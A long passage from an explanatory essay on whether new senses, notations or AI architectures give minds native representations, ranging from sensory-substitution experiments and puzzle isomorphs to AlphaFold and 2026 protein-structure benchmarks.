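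Deroy and Auvray think that learning to use a device is more like learning to read. Readers see letters, but the letters lead them to words they already know by ear. Similarly, a person who recognises a right angle in the sounds of the vOICe already knows what a right angle is. Deroy and Auvray cite a finding that users identify new objects faster when the objects belong to a category the users have trained on.

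Trained users' visual cortex becomes more active when they use a device, but this may not mean that they see. Deroy and Auvray describe an experiment in which researchers trained 13 blind people on the tongue display, then stimulated their visual cortex with magnetic pulses. Four of them felt sensations, all on the tongue.

The comparison with reading weakens the idea of a new native representation less than it seems to, because reading is itself a native representation. People acquire it over years of practice, not in eight hours. The more serious problem for the proposals is that reading gave people a second way to access words they already knew. If the devices work like that, they give access only to things their users can already think about. Deroy and Auvray knew of no tests with kinds of object that were wholly new to the users, such as the four-dimensional shapes that other researchers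 have shown people on screens.

### A belt that vibrates on its north side

Sensory augmentation delivers information that a species cannot otherwise sense. The feelSpace belt, from the University of Osnabrück in Germany, has vibrating elements around the waist, and the one facing north vibrates constantly. *Beyond sensory substitution* (Nagel, Carl and colleagues, 2005) presented work with such a belt as an attempt to create a new quality of experience. According to Nautilus, after six weeks the belt's first wearer could immediately point to his home from a town 100 miles away, though anyone who knows the map and which way is north can work out the same direction.

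König, Schumann and colleagues ran a more careful trial, described in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016). Nine people wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks and trained outdoors for about an hour and a half a day. Five others did the same training without a belt. On the first night after training began, the wearers spent more time in REM sleep, a stage that researchers associate with learning skills. Eight of the nine said they had developed a new sense of space. They described changes in how they perceived the relations between places and themselves, and didn't report feeling a magnetic field.

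The belt's wearers did not improve significantly on a task that required them to find their way back to a starting point, though a trial with so few people could easily miss a moderate benefit. Their reports of a new sense are also hard to interpret, because the researchers had picked people with good introspection, the wearers knew what the belt was for, and interviewers asked them about it every week.

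The belt helps with only part of path integration. A wearer who walks 30 metres east from home and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from home, which lies about 37 degrees west of south. The belt removes the need to keep track of turns, where small errors add up, but the wearer still has to combine the two lengths to work out the direction and distance home. Someone with a native representation of the route would know both without working them out. Blind people may have more to gain from the belt, since sighted people can already find their way by landmarks. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* describes a study in which the belt made blind participants better at pointing back to the start of a complex path. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* also reports better mobility, but in only two people, one blind from birth and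 one who lost their sight later.

### Infrared light for rats

Experiments on animals can bypass the sense organs. In 2013 Eric Thomson, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues at Duke University reported connecting an infrared detector to electrodes in the part of rats' brains that handles touch. In a version with four detectors around the head, published in 2016, rats took about four days to learn to go to whichever of four ports was giving off infrared light.

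Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, trained 41 rats on this task. Some had the electrodes in the visual cortex instead, and these typically learned it on the first day. Most of the rats had already learned the same task with visible lights, and the fast learners had probably transferred that skill. Six rats without that training learned at similar speeds whichever of the two brain areas had the electrodes. The first-day learning therefore may not show that a new signal needs a suitable module, though six rats is a small sample for showing that two speeds are equal.

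Six other rats had to combine infrared with ordinary sight. One port had both kinds of light, one had only visible light, one had only infrared and one had neither, and only the port with both gave a reward. A rat that ignored the infrared would have had to guess between the two ports with visible light, and would have been right half the time. Performance usually levelled off at about 75%, so the rats were using both.

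The new signal also didn't damage the old sense. Eight rats with electrodes in the touch area were as good as before at judging the width of a tunnel with their whiskers, and some improved. This counts against the capacity view's prediction that a new signal takes up room that other tasks need, although four lights may not need much room. The rats could already go towards a light, and they learned to go towards infrared as well.

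### Combining a new distance cue with sight

People combine their natural senses efficiently, which gives researchers a standard for new ones. Suppose your eyes put an object 20 metres away and your ears put it 24 metres away, and the variance of your errors (their average squared size) is 4 for sight and 12 for hearing. Sight is three times as precise, so the best estimate gives it three times the weight:

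(3 × 20 + 1 × 24) / 4 = 21 metres

The variance of this estimate is 1 / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3, which is lower than with sight alone. Adults come close to this ideal with familiar senses, but children typically don't until about age ten. Some models therefore predicted that combining a new sense with an old one would take a decade of daily experience.

Negen, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, tested this with twelve adults in virtual reality. A cartoon whale hid 10 to 35 metres away, and participants heard a click and then its echo. The delay between the two was about 57 thousandths of a second at 10 metres and increased with the whale's distance. Participants couldn't use this cue without training. They also saw a cloud of bubbles that was widest where the whale was most likely to be.

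After two hours of training, the variance of people's errors was about 16% lower with both cues than with the better one alone. An ideal combination would have lowered it by about 38%. When the researchers made the bubbles more or less reliable, all twelve people changed how much weight they gave them, which a fixed rule learned by heart wouldn't produce. They did this without being told whether their combined answers were right. The main results also held when the cue was a vibration on the wrist.

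*Multisensory Perception and Decision-Making With a New Sensory Skill* (Negen, Bird and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people were using a new cue by doing sums in their heads. Participants remembered strings of digits while judging distances, much as counting aloud would be a useful test in a four-dimensional maze. This did little harm to their judgments, and if anything they did better. One participant said that "you sort of get out of your head". The new cue also made easy decisions faster. However, the experiment could only have detected very large interference, and the cue didn't fuse with sight. When familiar cues fuse, people lose some access to each one and get worse at spotting conflicts between them, but these participants could still use each cue separately.

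More recent results are less encouraging. In *Learning new perceptual skills* (Scheller, Aston and colleagues, 2026), 78 people learned in an hour to judge depth from the pitch of a sound. With two familiar visual cues, 52 of 70 people were more precise than with their better cue alone, and the group came close to the ideal. With one familiar cue and the new one, only 31 of 63 were more precise, and the group as a whole gained no precision. Retests suggested that the differences between people were real, so some may learn to combine a new sense with familiar ones much more easily than others. The shorter training may explain part of the contrast with the whale experiment.

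Blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes give a better idea of what years of practice can do. Negen and colleagues cite work in which experts could distinguish a disc at 50 centimetres from one at 53 centimetres on three trials out of four. That difference changes the echo's delay by less than 0.2 milliseconds, though other qualities of the echo change too. In these experts, the visual cortex responds to the positions of sounds in a layout like the one it uses for images. So echolocation may well be a native representation, but it represents the same three-dimensional space that sight and touch do.

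### Colours outside the normal range

Colour vision allows a cleaner test of whether a mind can gain a dimension. Its number of dimensions is the number of coloured lights a person has to mix to match any other light. Most people need three, because they have three types of colour receptor, or cone. People who lack one type need only two.

In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz and colleagues used a virus to put the missing pigment gene into the eyes of two adult squirrel monkeys that were red–green colour-blind from birth. The monkeys could then tell apart colours they had previously confused. *Plasticity in perception*, a review, accepts that their colour discrimination became three-dimensional but says nobody knows how the change affected what they experienced. The monkeys may have used existing pathways, which would not be surprising, since some females of the species naturally have three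 types of cone.

*Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* is more sceptical. A cone signals only how much light it catches, so the monkeys' brains could have gone on treating the altered cones as ordinary green ones. A red patch might then have looked uneven, because the altered cones caught more of its light than their neighbours did, and the monkeys could have picked it out without seeing a new colour. Cornelissen and Brenner proposed training monkeys to tell red discs from green ones, and their simulations suggested that new pigment alone wouldn't be enough. Even success might not show that the monkeys saw a new colour, because they could compare treated and untreated parts of the eye. For the question of native representations, though, what red felt like to the monkeys matters less than whether they could recognise it as easily as any other colour, in any part of the eye.

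Some women are born with four types of cone. According to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, a 2026 review, most of them don't have four-dimensional colour vision, probably because the brain doesn't compare the extra type's signals with the others'. The mantis shrimp has up to 16 types of light receptor but distinguishes colours less finely than that number would allow, because it recognises them by scanning, which is faster. What an animal gains from extra receptors depends on how its brain uses their signals.

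Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, changed the signals the eye sends without altering the eye itself. Natural light that stimulates the middle type of cone always stimulates at least one of the other types too, because their ranges of sensitivity overlap. The researchers mapped the cones in a small part of each person's retina, tracked the eye's movements, and aimed tiny doses of laser light at the middle type alone. About two-thirds of the light that cones caught went to neighbouring cells, but all the people tested still saw a blue-green more saturated than any natural one, which the researchers named "olo". Participants had to add white light to olo before it matched the purest natural blue-green. When the researchers deliberately aimed the laser two cones off target, the effect disappeared. Five people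 made 222 colour matches, on a patch that looked less than twice as wide as the full moon.

Olo is a new colour, but people described it as "teal" or "green, a little blue". It lies outside the normal range but within the same three dimensions of colour vision, so the brain used its existing format to interpret a signal it had never received.

### What a device for code would have to add

Adults and rats can learn to use new signals, sometimes within hours. But most of the tasks they did with them, such as recognising a shape, judging a distance or going to a light, were already possible by other means. The whale experiments come closest to showing a new skill that is nearly effortless, which is converting one delay into one distance. As with the four-dimensional mazes, a trial of a new format would have to include questions that people hadn't practised.

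In a discussion of Sotala's paper on digital minds, a reader pointed out that compass belts and tongue displays already give people something like new senses, but doubted that anyone could find a more direct way to deliver code than a flat image. The reader suggested that a mind running on a computer could feed a program's bits into a suitable area of its simulated neurons and let them adapt. Sotala's broader idea was that a mind with a weather simulation built in might notice its details as quickly as people notice the details of a picture. Sotala noted that people can study only a small part of such a simulation at a time, so they easily miss subtle errors.

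Feeding in a program's raw bits would probably not be enough, because neighbouring characters can have little to do with each other, while a line may depend on another hundreds of lines away. Neighbouring points in an image, by contrast, usually belong to the same object. The rats' detectors kept a similar order, with signals from the left going to the right side of the brain, as in ordinary touch and vision.

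The rainfall function from earlier has a little over 200 characters, not counting indentation, so a tongue display with 400 points could present all of it at once. The wearer would feel every character but still not notice that the function skips the last day. If the display instead showed the code sense's record of positions, with one point for each day the function read in a list of thirty, the wearer would feel a row of 29 points with a gap at the end. This would need far fewer points, but somebody would first have to work out that the positions were worth showing.

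## Experiments that change the notation and keep the problem

The experiments with the game of fifteen kept the rules and changed only the layout. Researchers have done the same with other puzzles and with algebra. Often each person tries several versions, so the solver's memory and speed stay the same across them.

### Monsters and globes

Two puzzles are isomorphs if every position and legal move in one corresponds to exactly one in the other, as in the game of fifteen and noughts and crosses. Their shortest solutions are equally long, so any difference in difficulty must come from how they are presented. The Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle with disks on three pegs, has many isomorphs. In one, three monsters of different sizes pass three globes to one another. A monster can pass on only its largest globe, and only to a monster who doesn't have a larger one. The globes correspond to the disks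 and the monsters to the pegs. In another, the monsters keep their globes but change the globes' sizes, so the monsters correspond to the disks and the three sizes to the pegs.

*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reviews how people did on these puzzles. People took about twice as long to solve the versions that involve changing the globes as the versions that involve passing them. In experiments that Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon published in 1985, the hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with pegs and disks.

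The researchers attribute the difficulty to working memory. People compared two globes faster when one monster held both than when two monsters held them, because in the second case they had to remember one size. In the version with changing sizes, people also have to imagine a new size before they can compare it. In a computer model of the task, Kotovsky and Kushmerick gave working memory room for about five chunks. They estimated that the longest rule in the changing version takes up all five until people have learned it, so imagining a single globe exceeds the memory's capacity.

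People spent most of their time making slow moves that left them as far from the goal as when they started. Once practice had made the rules easier to remember, they could plan two moves at a time and finished within about a minute, at much the same speed in every version. This fits the capacity view, because the bad form was harder only while it overloaded a small memory. A mind with room for ten chunks might find the monster and peg versions about equally easy. The gap in difficulty was also much smaller when other researchers had people move the pieces on a computer, instead of using pencil and paper while thinking aloud.

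People don't readily apply what they learn from one version of a problem to another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), practice on a passing version didn't help people with a changing version until their third try.

### Rules built into cups of coffee

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested what happens when objects make a problem's rules hard to break, so that people don't have to remember them. They told students about a waitress who has to rearrange three oranges on three plates, moving one at a time. An orange can go only to a plate where it will be the largest, and only the largest orange on a plate can leave it. All three start on the middle plate, and they must end with the large one on the left, the medium one in the middle and the small one on the right. The shortest solution has seven moves: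 large to the right, medium to the left, large to the left, small to the right, large to the right, medium to the middle, large to the left.

In another version, the oranges became rings on poles. The top ring had to come off first, so nobody needed to memorise the rule about which piece could leave. A third version used full cups of coffee. A cup couldn't move while another stood on it, and putting a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee. Eighteen students played all three versions in random order.

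| Version | Rules to remember | Games in which the smallest object reached its place first |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 11 of 18 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 10 of 18 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 16 of 18 |

Students were fastest with the cups and slowest with the oranges, though the difference between cups and rings was too small to be sure of. Nobody broke a rule that was built into the objects. The cups also seem to have led students to a good strategy, since only three more moves are needed once the smallest object is in place. The versions differed in other ways, and the coffee rule works only for people who know that waitresses shouldn't spill things. But the same students played every version, so differences in memory between students can't explain why the cups were easier.

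Zhang and Norman think that memorised rules use up working memory that people need for planning, but another of their experiments suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They gave 36 students versions of the Tower of Hanoi in which sizes, colours or positions represented the disks and the pegs. When colours represented the disks, students had to memorise that red outranked green and green outranked yellow, whereas they could see which of two sizes was larger. Having to memorise this order made no significant difference. Students solved the puzzle significantly faster with positions, even compared with sizes. Position seems to suit the visual system better, an advantage we wouldn't expect if notation helped only by freeing memory.

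### Seventy-three times twenty-seven

Zhang and Norman also use 73 × 27 as an example of how numerals affect arithmetic. In modern numerals, the problem takes four single-digit multiplications: 7 × 3, 7 × 7, 2 × 3 and 2 × 7. Carrying the 2 from 21 takes one addition, and adding the rows 511 and 1,460 takes two more, in the tens and hundreds columns. The total is seven steps to reach 1,971.

In Roman numerals the problem is LXXIII × XXVII. Someone working directly with the letters has to multiply each of the six letters in the first number by each of the five in the second. L × X gives D, X × X gives C, and so on for thirty products. Together they produce this pile of letters:

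| D | C | L | X | V | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

The person then exchanges five I's for a V, pairs of V's for X's, and so on up to M. Ten exchanges leave MDCCCCLXXI, which people usually shorten to MCMLXXI. This takes forty steps, not counting sorting the letters.

Multiplying in Arabic numerals requires memorizing the 36 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, while Roman numerals made of I, V, X and L require only six, apart from multiplying by I. Arabic numerals therefore save steps partly by using more long-term memory.

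The Roman numerals' disadvantage also doesn't grow as the archivists' did. Without shortenings such as IV for IIII, an average digit takes two and a half Roman letters, so multiplying long numbers takes about six times as many products as with Arabic numerals, whatever their length. A clerk who worked six times faster could make up for that. The Romans did much of their arithmetic on counting boards and used the numerals to record the results.

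### Diagrams, formulas and spacing

A diagram can make a larger difference. In 1987 Jill Larkin and Simon analysed problems about ropes and pulleys, which can be described by a list of sentences or a drawing. If the solution uses twenty sentences one at a time, and they are listed in random order, someone who searches from the top each time reads about 200 sentences in total. With the drawing, they can follow the rope to the next pulley. With twice as many sentences, the reading takes four times as long, but following the ropes takes only twice as long. Sorting the list would help too, but only with one kind of question, as with the archivists' files. Larkin and Simon also stressed that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it.

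Kenneth Iverson, who invented the programming language APL, argued in his 1979 Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, that a good notation suggests new ideas and keeps unimportant details out of the way. In APL, `+/⍳5` adds up the numbers from 1 to 5, and `×/⍳5` multiplies them. Modern versions can also find the wettest two days in the rainfall list from earlier:

`⌈/2+/0 2 1 0 4 5`

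Read from the right, this expression adds each pair of neighbours to get 2, 3, 1, 4 and 9, then picks the largest. The programmer doesn't write where the loop should stop, so they can't make the off-by-one error, much as the coffee cups kept students from breaking a rule. Finding which days gave the largest sum takes a few more symbols. But Iverson supported his case with examples rather than measurements, and people who haven't learned the symbols can't read the expression.

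In 2007 David Landy and Robert Goldstone had people judge whether equations were valid, and varied the spacing and other visual groupings, which have no mathematical meaning. People were most accurate when the grouping agreed with the order of operations. For example, 2+3 × 4 equals 14, but the spacing can lead people to add first and answer 20. This suggests that experienced readers of algebra partly see which symbols belong together instead of applying a rule, which makes them fast but also prone to visual illusions.

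Programmers can also be misled by spacing. In 2014 Apple fixed a security flaw caused by a duplicated line of code. The extra line was indented as though it depended on the condition above it, but C ignores indentation, so the line always ran and the program skipped a security check. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong together, so the computer groups the lines the same way a reader does.

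### An abacus in the head

Some people learn a notation so well that they no longer need the physical object it is used with. Mental abacus users, for example, calculate by imagining an abacus and moving its beads. Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four worth one, so seven is represented by the five-bead and two of the one-beads.

Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied children in India who had learned to calculate on an imagined abacus. They concluded that the children kept the abacus in visual working memory, with each column as a separate unit. A verbal task during calculation disturbed practised users relatively little, which suggests that they weren't doing the sums in words.

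Users of an imagined abacus seem able to hold only three or four columns at a time, and four are just enough for the answer to 73 × 27. Most people can remember about seven spoken digits, so the imagined abacus holds fewer digits than ordinary memory does. Its advantage is that moving the beads to add a number leaves the result in place for the next step. This makes users fast but doesn't let them hold more digits, so longer numbers still exceed their limit.

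In a three-year trial published in 2016, David Barner and colleagues randomly assigned children to learn mental abacus or take extra lessons in ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic abilities didn't improve. This is strong evidence that a new format can improve performance without adding capacity, although children who started with better spatial working memory gained more from the training.

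### Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. For this to hold, they say, the notebook must be constantly available, easy to consult and automatically trusted.

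In the video game Tetris, players fit falling blocks together. Research on the game found that turning a block on the screen took about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the head took about one second. *Distributed Cognition* (2000) argues that the physical world offers more than additional memory, because it lets people use different mental processes for a task. Tetris players, for example, can turn a block on the screen and look at it instead of rotating it mentally.

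Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. A notebook also lacks characteristic features of human memory, such as chunking. Clark and Chalmers could reply that only the notebook's role counts, which would make the dispute mostly about how to define a mind. For native representations, the practical differences matter more. Inga may remember the exhibition without trying when she walks past the museum's street, while Otto will think of it only if something makes him open the notebook.

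### What it costs to consult a tool

Tools can reveal almost everything that a code sense would show about the rainfall function. Suppose the list has thirty figures and the run is one day long. The function handles the first day before its loop starts, so the loop should go round 29 times, once for each remaining day. A debugger, which runs a program one step at a time, would show it going round 28 times, but the programmer would have to notice that the last pass was missing. A plot of the positions the function reads would show the gap, as the tongue display would, but somebody would have to think of drawing it. A proof checker would not certify that no run has a larger total than the one returned, but the programmer would first have to state that requirement precisely, which takes much of the thought they should have given to the mistake.

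Consulting tools also takes time. If a programmer could ask about one line of code every five seconds, checking 10,000 lines would take nearly 14 hours. Nobody would ask about every line, but a native representation would make the suspicious ones stand out without any questions. Some tools come close to this, such as the compiler GCC, which gained a warning about misleading indentation after Apple's mistake. A warning takes little attention when it is rare and usually right, but programmers soon learn to ignore one that often raises false alarms.

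AI systems can now draw a plot or write a formal statement on request, so changing the representation takes much less work. But people may get the answer without learning the representation. In a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version designed to give hints. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint version than without AI. Compared with students who had never had a chatbot, the first group scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI, and the second group scored about the same.

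The grandmasters who learned concepts from AlphaZero are a more hopeful example. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside the program for concepts that were missing from human games, then chose positions that illustrated them. The four players tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then did better on new positions. With only four players, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice with the puzzles. They also learned the concepts from moves on an ordinary chessboard, a form they had known since childhood.

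## Protein-structure prediction as a test of machine intuition for molecules

Designers can change an AI system's internal representations, whereas a new notation leaves the reader's mind unchanged. Designers have done this for molecules, in programs that predict protein shapes far better than any person can. Every two years, independent assessors test these programs on unpublished shapes. Chemistry was an obvious candidate for the new senses that Sotala imagined, so these programs are a good place to look for one.

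### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. A typical chain has a few hundred of them, called residues. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape includes a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule and lets the iron pick up and release oxygen.

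The order of a protein's amino acids mostly determines its shape, and anyone with the full structure can read the order off it. In Simon's terms, the two are close to informationally equivalent, but working out the shape from the order is extremely hard. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Trying ten trillion a second would take more than 10^27 years. Real proteins often fold in under a second, so they don't try every shape, and a program that predicts the shape can't either.

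Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, write that simulating the physical forces is impractical even for moderate-sized proteins. Measuring one structure in the laboratory takes months to years. By then, researchers had measured the structures of around 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

### Folding proteins by eye

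People can't tell a protein's shape by looking at its amino-acid sequence, but they can do useful work on the shape once it is on a screen. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that his laboratory ran its folding program, Rosetta, on volunteers' computers, with a screen saver that showed the protein folding. Volunteers wrote in to say the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better. This led to Foldit, a game in which players pull and twist a protein with a mouse while the program scores the result and marks colliding atoms and empty gaps.

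In 2010 Seth Cooper and colleagues reported on ten Foldit puzzles whose answers were not yet public. Players clearly beat the program Rosetta on five and did about as well on three. In a later contest, described in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, Foldit players, undergraduates, trained crystallographers and automatic programs competed to build a structure that fit laboratory measurements, and a team of Foldit players built the most accurate one.

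Foldit works somewhat like the square in the game of fifteen. It turns a chemical problem into a spatial one that players can work on by eye without knowing much chemistry. But the program calculates the score, and players need hours or days for one protein. Their skill also lies in improving a shape. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* reports that players were still improving published structures in 2025, years after programs had overtaken them at prediction.

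### Related sequences and a table of pairs

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, became well known in 2020 at the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a blind test held every two years. Its median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. A version that Jumper and colleagues released afterwards took about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a 384-residue protein.

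The program first searches databases for related sequences, usually versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up. Suppose residue 12 is positively charged and residue 47 negatively charged in most species, but in a few species both charges are reversed. Reversing only one charge would have removed the attraction between them, so the two residues are probably neighbours in the folded protein, although 34 others lie between them on the chain. This inference requires no physics beyond the idea that opposite charges attract, and a program can learn such pairings from statistics alone.

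AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with a row and a column for every residue. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing how two residues relate. In each of 48 successive blocks, the network uses the aligned sequences to update the table and uses the table to help process the sequences.

The table suits the problem because rotating a protein doesn't change the distances between its residues. A full set of correct distances determines the shape, except that a shape and its mirror image have the same distances. The difference between mirror images matters here, as it does for the two forms of carvone. Jumper and colleagues deal with it mainly in training, by scoring each predicted atom's position relative to the orientation of individual residues.

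### Keeping the distances consistent

A table of distances between residues can easily describe an impossible shape. Suppose the estimates put residue A 6 ångströms from B, and B 5 ångströms from C. Then A and C must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart (6 − 5 and 6 + 5), so an estimate of 14 for that distance would contradict the other two.

Other residues narrow the range. If D is 4 ångströms from both A and C, then A and C are at most 8 apart. If E is 12 from A and 5 from C, then A and C are at least 7 apart. These two triangles narrow the range from 1–11 ångströms to 7–8 without a direct measurement of the distance from A to C. In a chain of 100 residues, each pair belongs to 98 triangles, and there are 161,700 triangles in total.

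The triangle updates in AlphaFold 2 follow this pattern. To revise the cell for A and C, the network combines the cell for A and B with the cell for B and C, and repeats this with every other residue in place of B. The cells hold learned numbers instead of plain distances, and the network learns how to combine them rather than calculating the limits above. The designers supplied only the rule that information should flow around triangles.

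This is a pure case of built-in structure, since the rule holds for any set of points in space. It also takes a lot of computation, because a protein twice as long has about eight times as many triangles.

### Placing residues in space

The last part of AlphaFold 2, the structure module, turns the table into positions. It treats each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle of three atoms. According to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*, all the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them in eight rounds. It can temporarily break the chain so that all parts of the protein adjust at once.

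AlphaFold 2's structure module is equivariant, meaning that rotating or shifting its input rotates or shifts its output in the same way. Suppose a residue on a flat sheet is at (3, 0), facing right, and the module moves it one unit forward to (4, 0). If someone first turns the whole sheet a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the residue starts at (0, 3), facing up, and moves to (0, 4), which is where the same quarter-turn takes (4, 0). A module that instead learned to add 1 to the first coordinate would move the turned residue to (1, 3), so its answer would depend on the sheet's orientation. AlphaFold 2 avoids this by expressing each move relative to the residue's own position and direction.

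A network without equivariance has to learn from examples that a rotated protein is the same protein. Covering all orientations at intervals of about ten degrees takes roughly 15,000 copies of each structure. Such a network may need far fewer in practice, but an equivariant network needs only one.

### What happened when designers removed parts

Jumper and colleagues retrained AlphaFold 2 with various parts missing. Removing equivariant attention, which the structure module uses to relate residues by their positions, reduced accuracy only slightly. The loss was much larger when they also removed recycling, which feeds the network's output back in for another pass, so the two apparently have overlapping functions. Replacing the triangle updates with a more ordinary mechanism, along with two smaller changes, clearly reduced accuracy. There are two kinds of triangle update, and either one alone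 gave accurate structures, though using both worked better.

Accuracy also fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 helped little. Removing one of two large sequence databases lowered the average score by less than a point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

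After the network predicted a structure, a conventional program adjusted the atoms using explicitly calculated physical forces. This removed some impossible bond lengths and overlaps but did not bring the structures closer to the measured ones.

These tests remove one or two parts at a time from a system whose designers tuned all the parts together. They show what this design relied on, but a different design might work without the triangles.

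### Dropping the built-in geometry

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, has less geometry built in than its predecessor. It handles proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It keeps the table of pairs and the triangle updates, but it relies less on aligned sequences and replaces the equivariant structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from a random cloud of atoms and gradually removes the noise. DeepMind trained the system on randomly rotated copies of structures. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on many kinds of complex, but it sometimes got handedness wrong. In one benchmark, about 4% of its predictions for small molecules had the wrong mirror-image form at some atom.

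*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, went much further. It uses standard transformer blocks, the components behind large language models, without aligned sequences, a table of pairs, triangle updates or equivariant parts. It learns about rotation from rotated examples and gets its information about the sequence from ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences.

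The table gives average TM-scores, which run from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. Two unrelated proteins typically score below 0.2.

| Model | Triangle updates | Source of evolutionary information | Easier test (CAMEO22) | Harder test (CASP14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | yes | aligned sequences | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | yes | language model | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | no | language model | 0.837 | 0.720 |
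| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | no | language model | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold and the large SimpleFold make the fairest comparison, because both use a language model in place of aligned sequences. They score about the same, so the triangles don't seem essential. AlphaFold 2 scores much higher on the harder test, which suggests that its aligned sequences help most with difficult proteins. Increasing SimpleFold's parameters thirtyfold raised its score on that test by 0.11, which is less than the remaining gap to AlphaFold 2.

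This could count as a partial success for the capacity view, but SimpleFold may have picked up some triangle geometry from its training examples. Its largest version trained on nearly nine million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which have that geometry built in, predicted the rest.

SimpleFold also isn't completely general. Its designers grouped atoms by residue, limited which atoms could exchange information in some layers, and supplied standard local shapes for each amino acid.

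### Blind tests and the best systems of 2026

Predicting the structure of single proteins was almost routine by CASP16, the 2024 round. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the entrants collectively predicted the overall fold of every target correctly. Complexes of several proteins were much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, and that each group got only about a quarter of these right. CASP's organisers said the results suggested a plateau. They also said that deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA and DNA, and that both failed badly without a similar known structure.

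The organisers chose the categories for CASP17 to test these weak spots. The results came out at the end of November 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and China's national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers more evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best candidate. The information came from the winning team's own centre and consists of rankings, so it doesn't show whether anyone has got past the plateau.

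Some of the strongest claims come from outside CASP. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that has the same parent company as DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports that IsoDDE had a 50% success rate at placing small molecules in proteins unlike those in its training data, more than 26 percentage points above AlphaFold 3. The company ran this comparison itself.

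In May, Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2, which combines a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences with components from AlphaFold 3. *biological molecules as language* reports that ESMFold2 scored 79% against AlphaFold 3's 82% in one comparison with aligned sequences. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, Martin Steinegger, who works on sequence databases for AlphaFold, said his biggest question was how ESMFold2 would do on proteins very different from known ones. The first ESMFold was not especially good at them.

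General-purpose AI is still far behind specialised models at predicting protein structures. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its language models matched specialised ones on many protein-design problems, but named whole-structure prediction as a clear weakness. HeadTopics reported average TM-scores of 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for an unreleased research model, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2, in *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*. Design may be easier because the designer can choose a simple shape, such as a bundle of coils, whereas prediction must handle whatever evolution produced.

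*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 AI coding agents on CASP16 proteins. The agents could write any program but could not use a specialised neural network. The best agent averaged 56.9 points out of 100 with access to sequence and structure databases, and 24.1 without. Agents approached AlphaFold 3's scores when the databases held a close match, but scored less than half as much when a search found no match. On the universality view, such an agent could in principle compute what AlphaFold computes, but evidently not by reasoning and writing code under a time limit.

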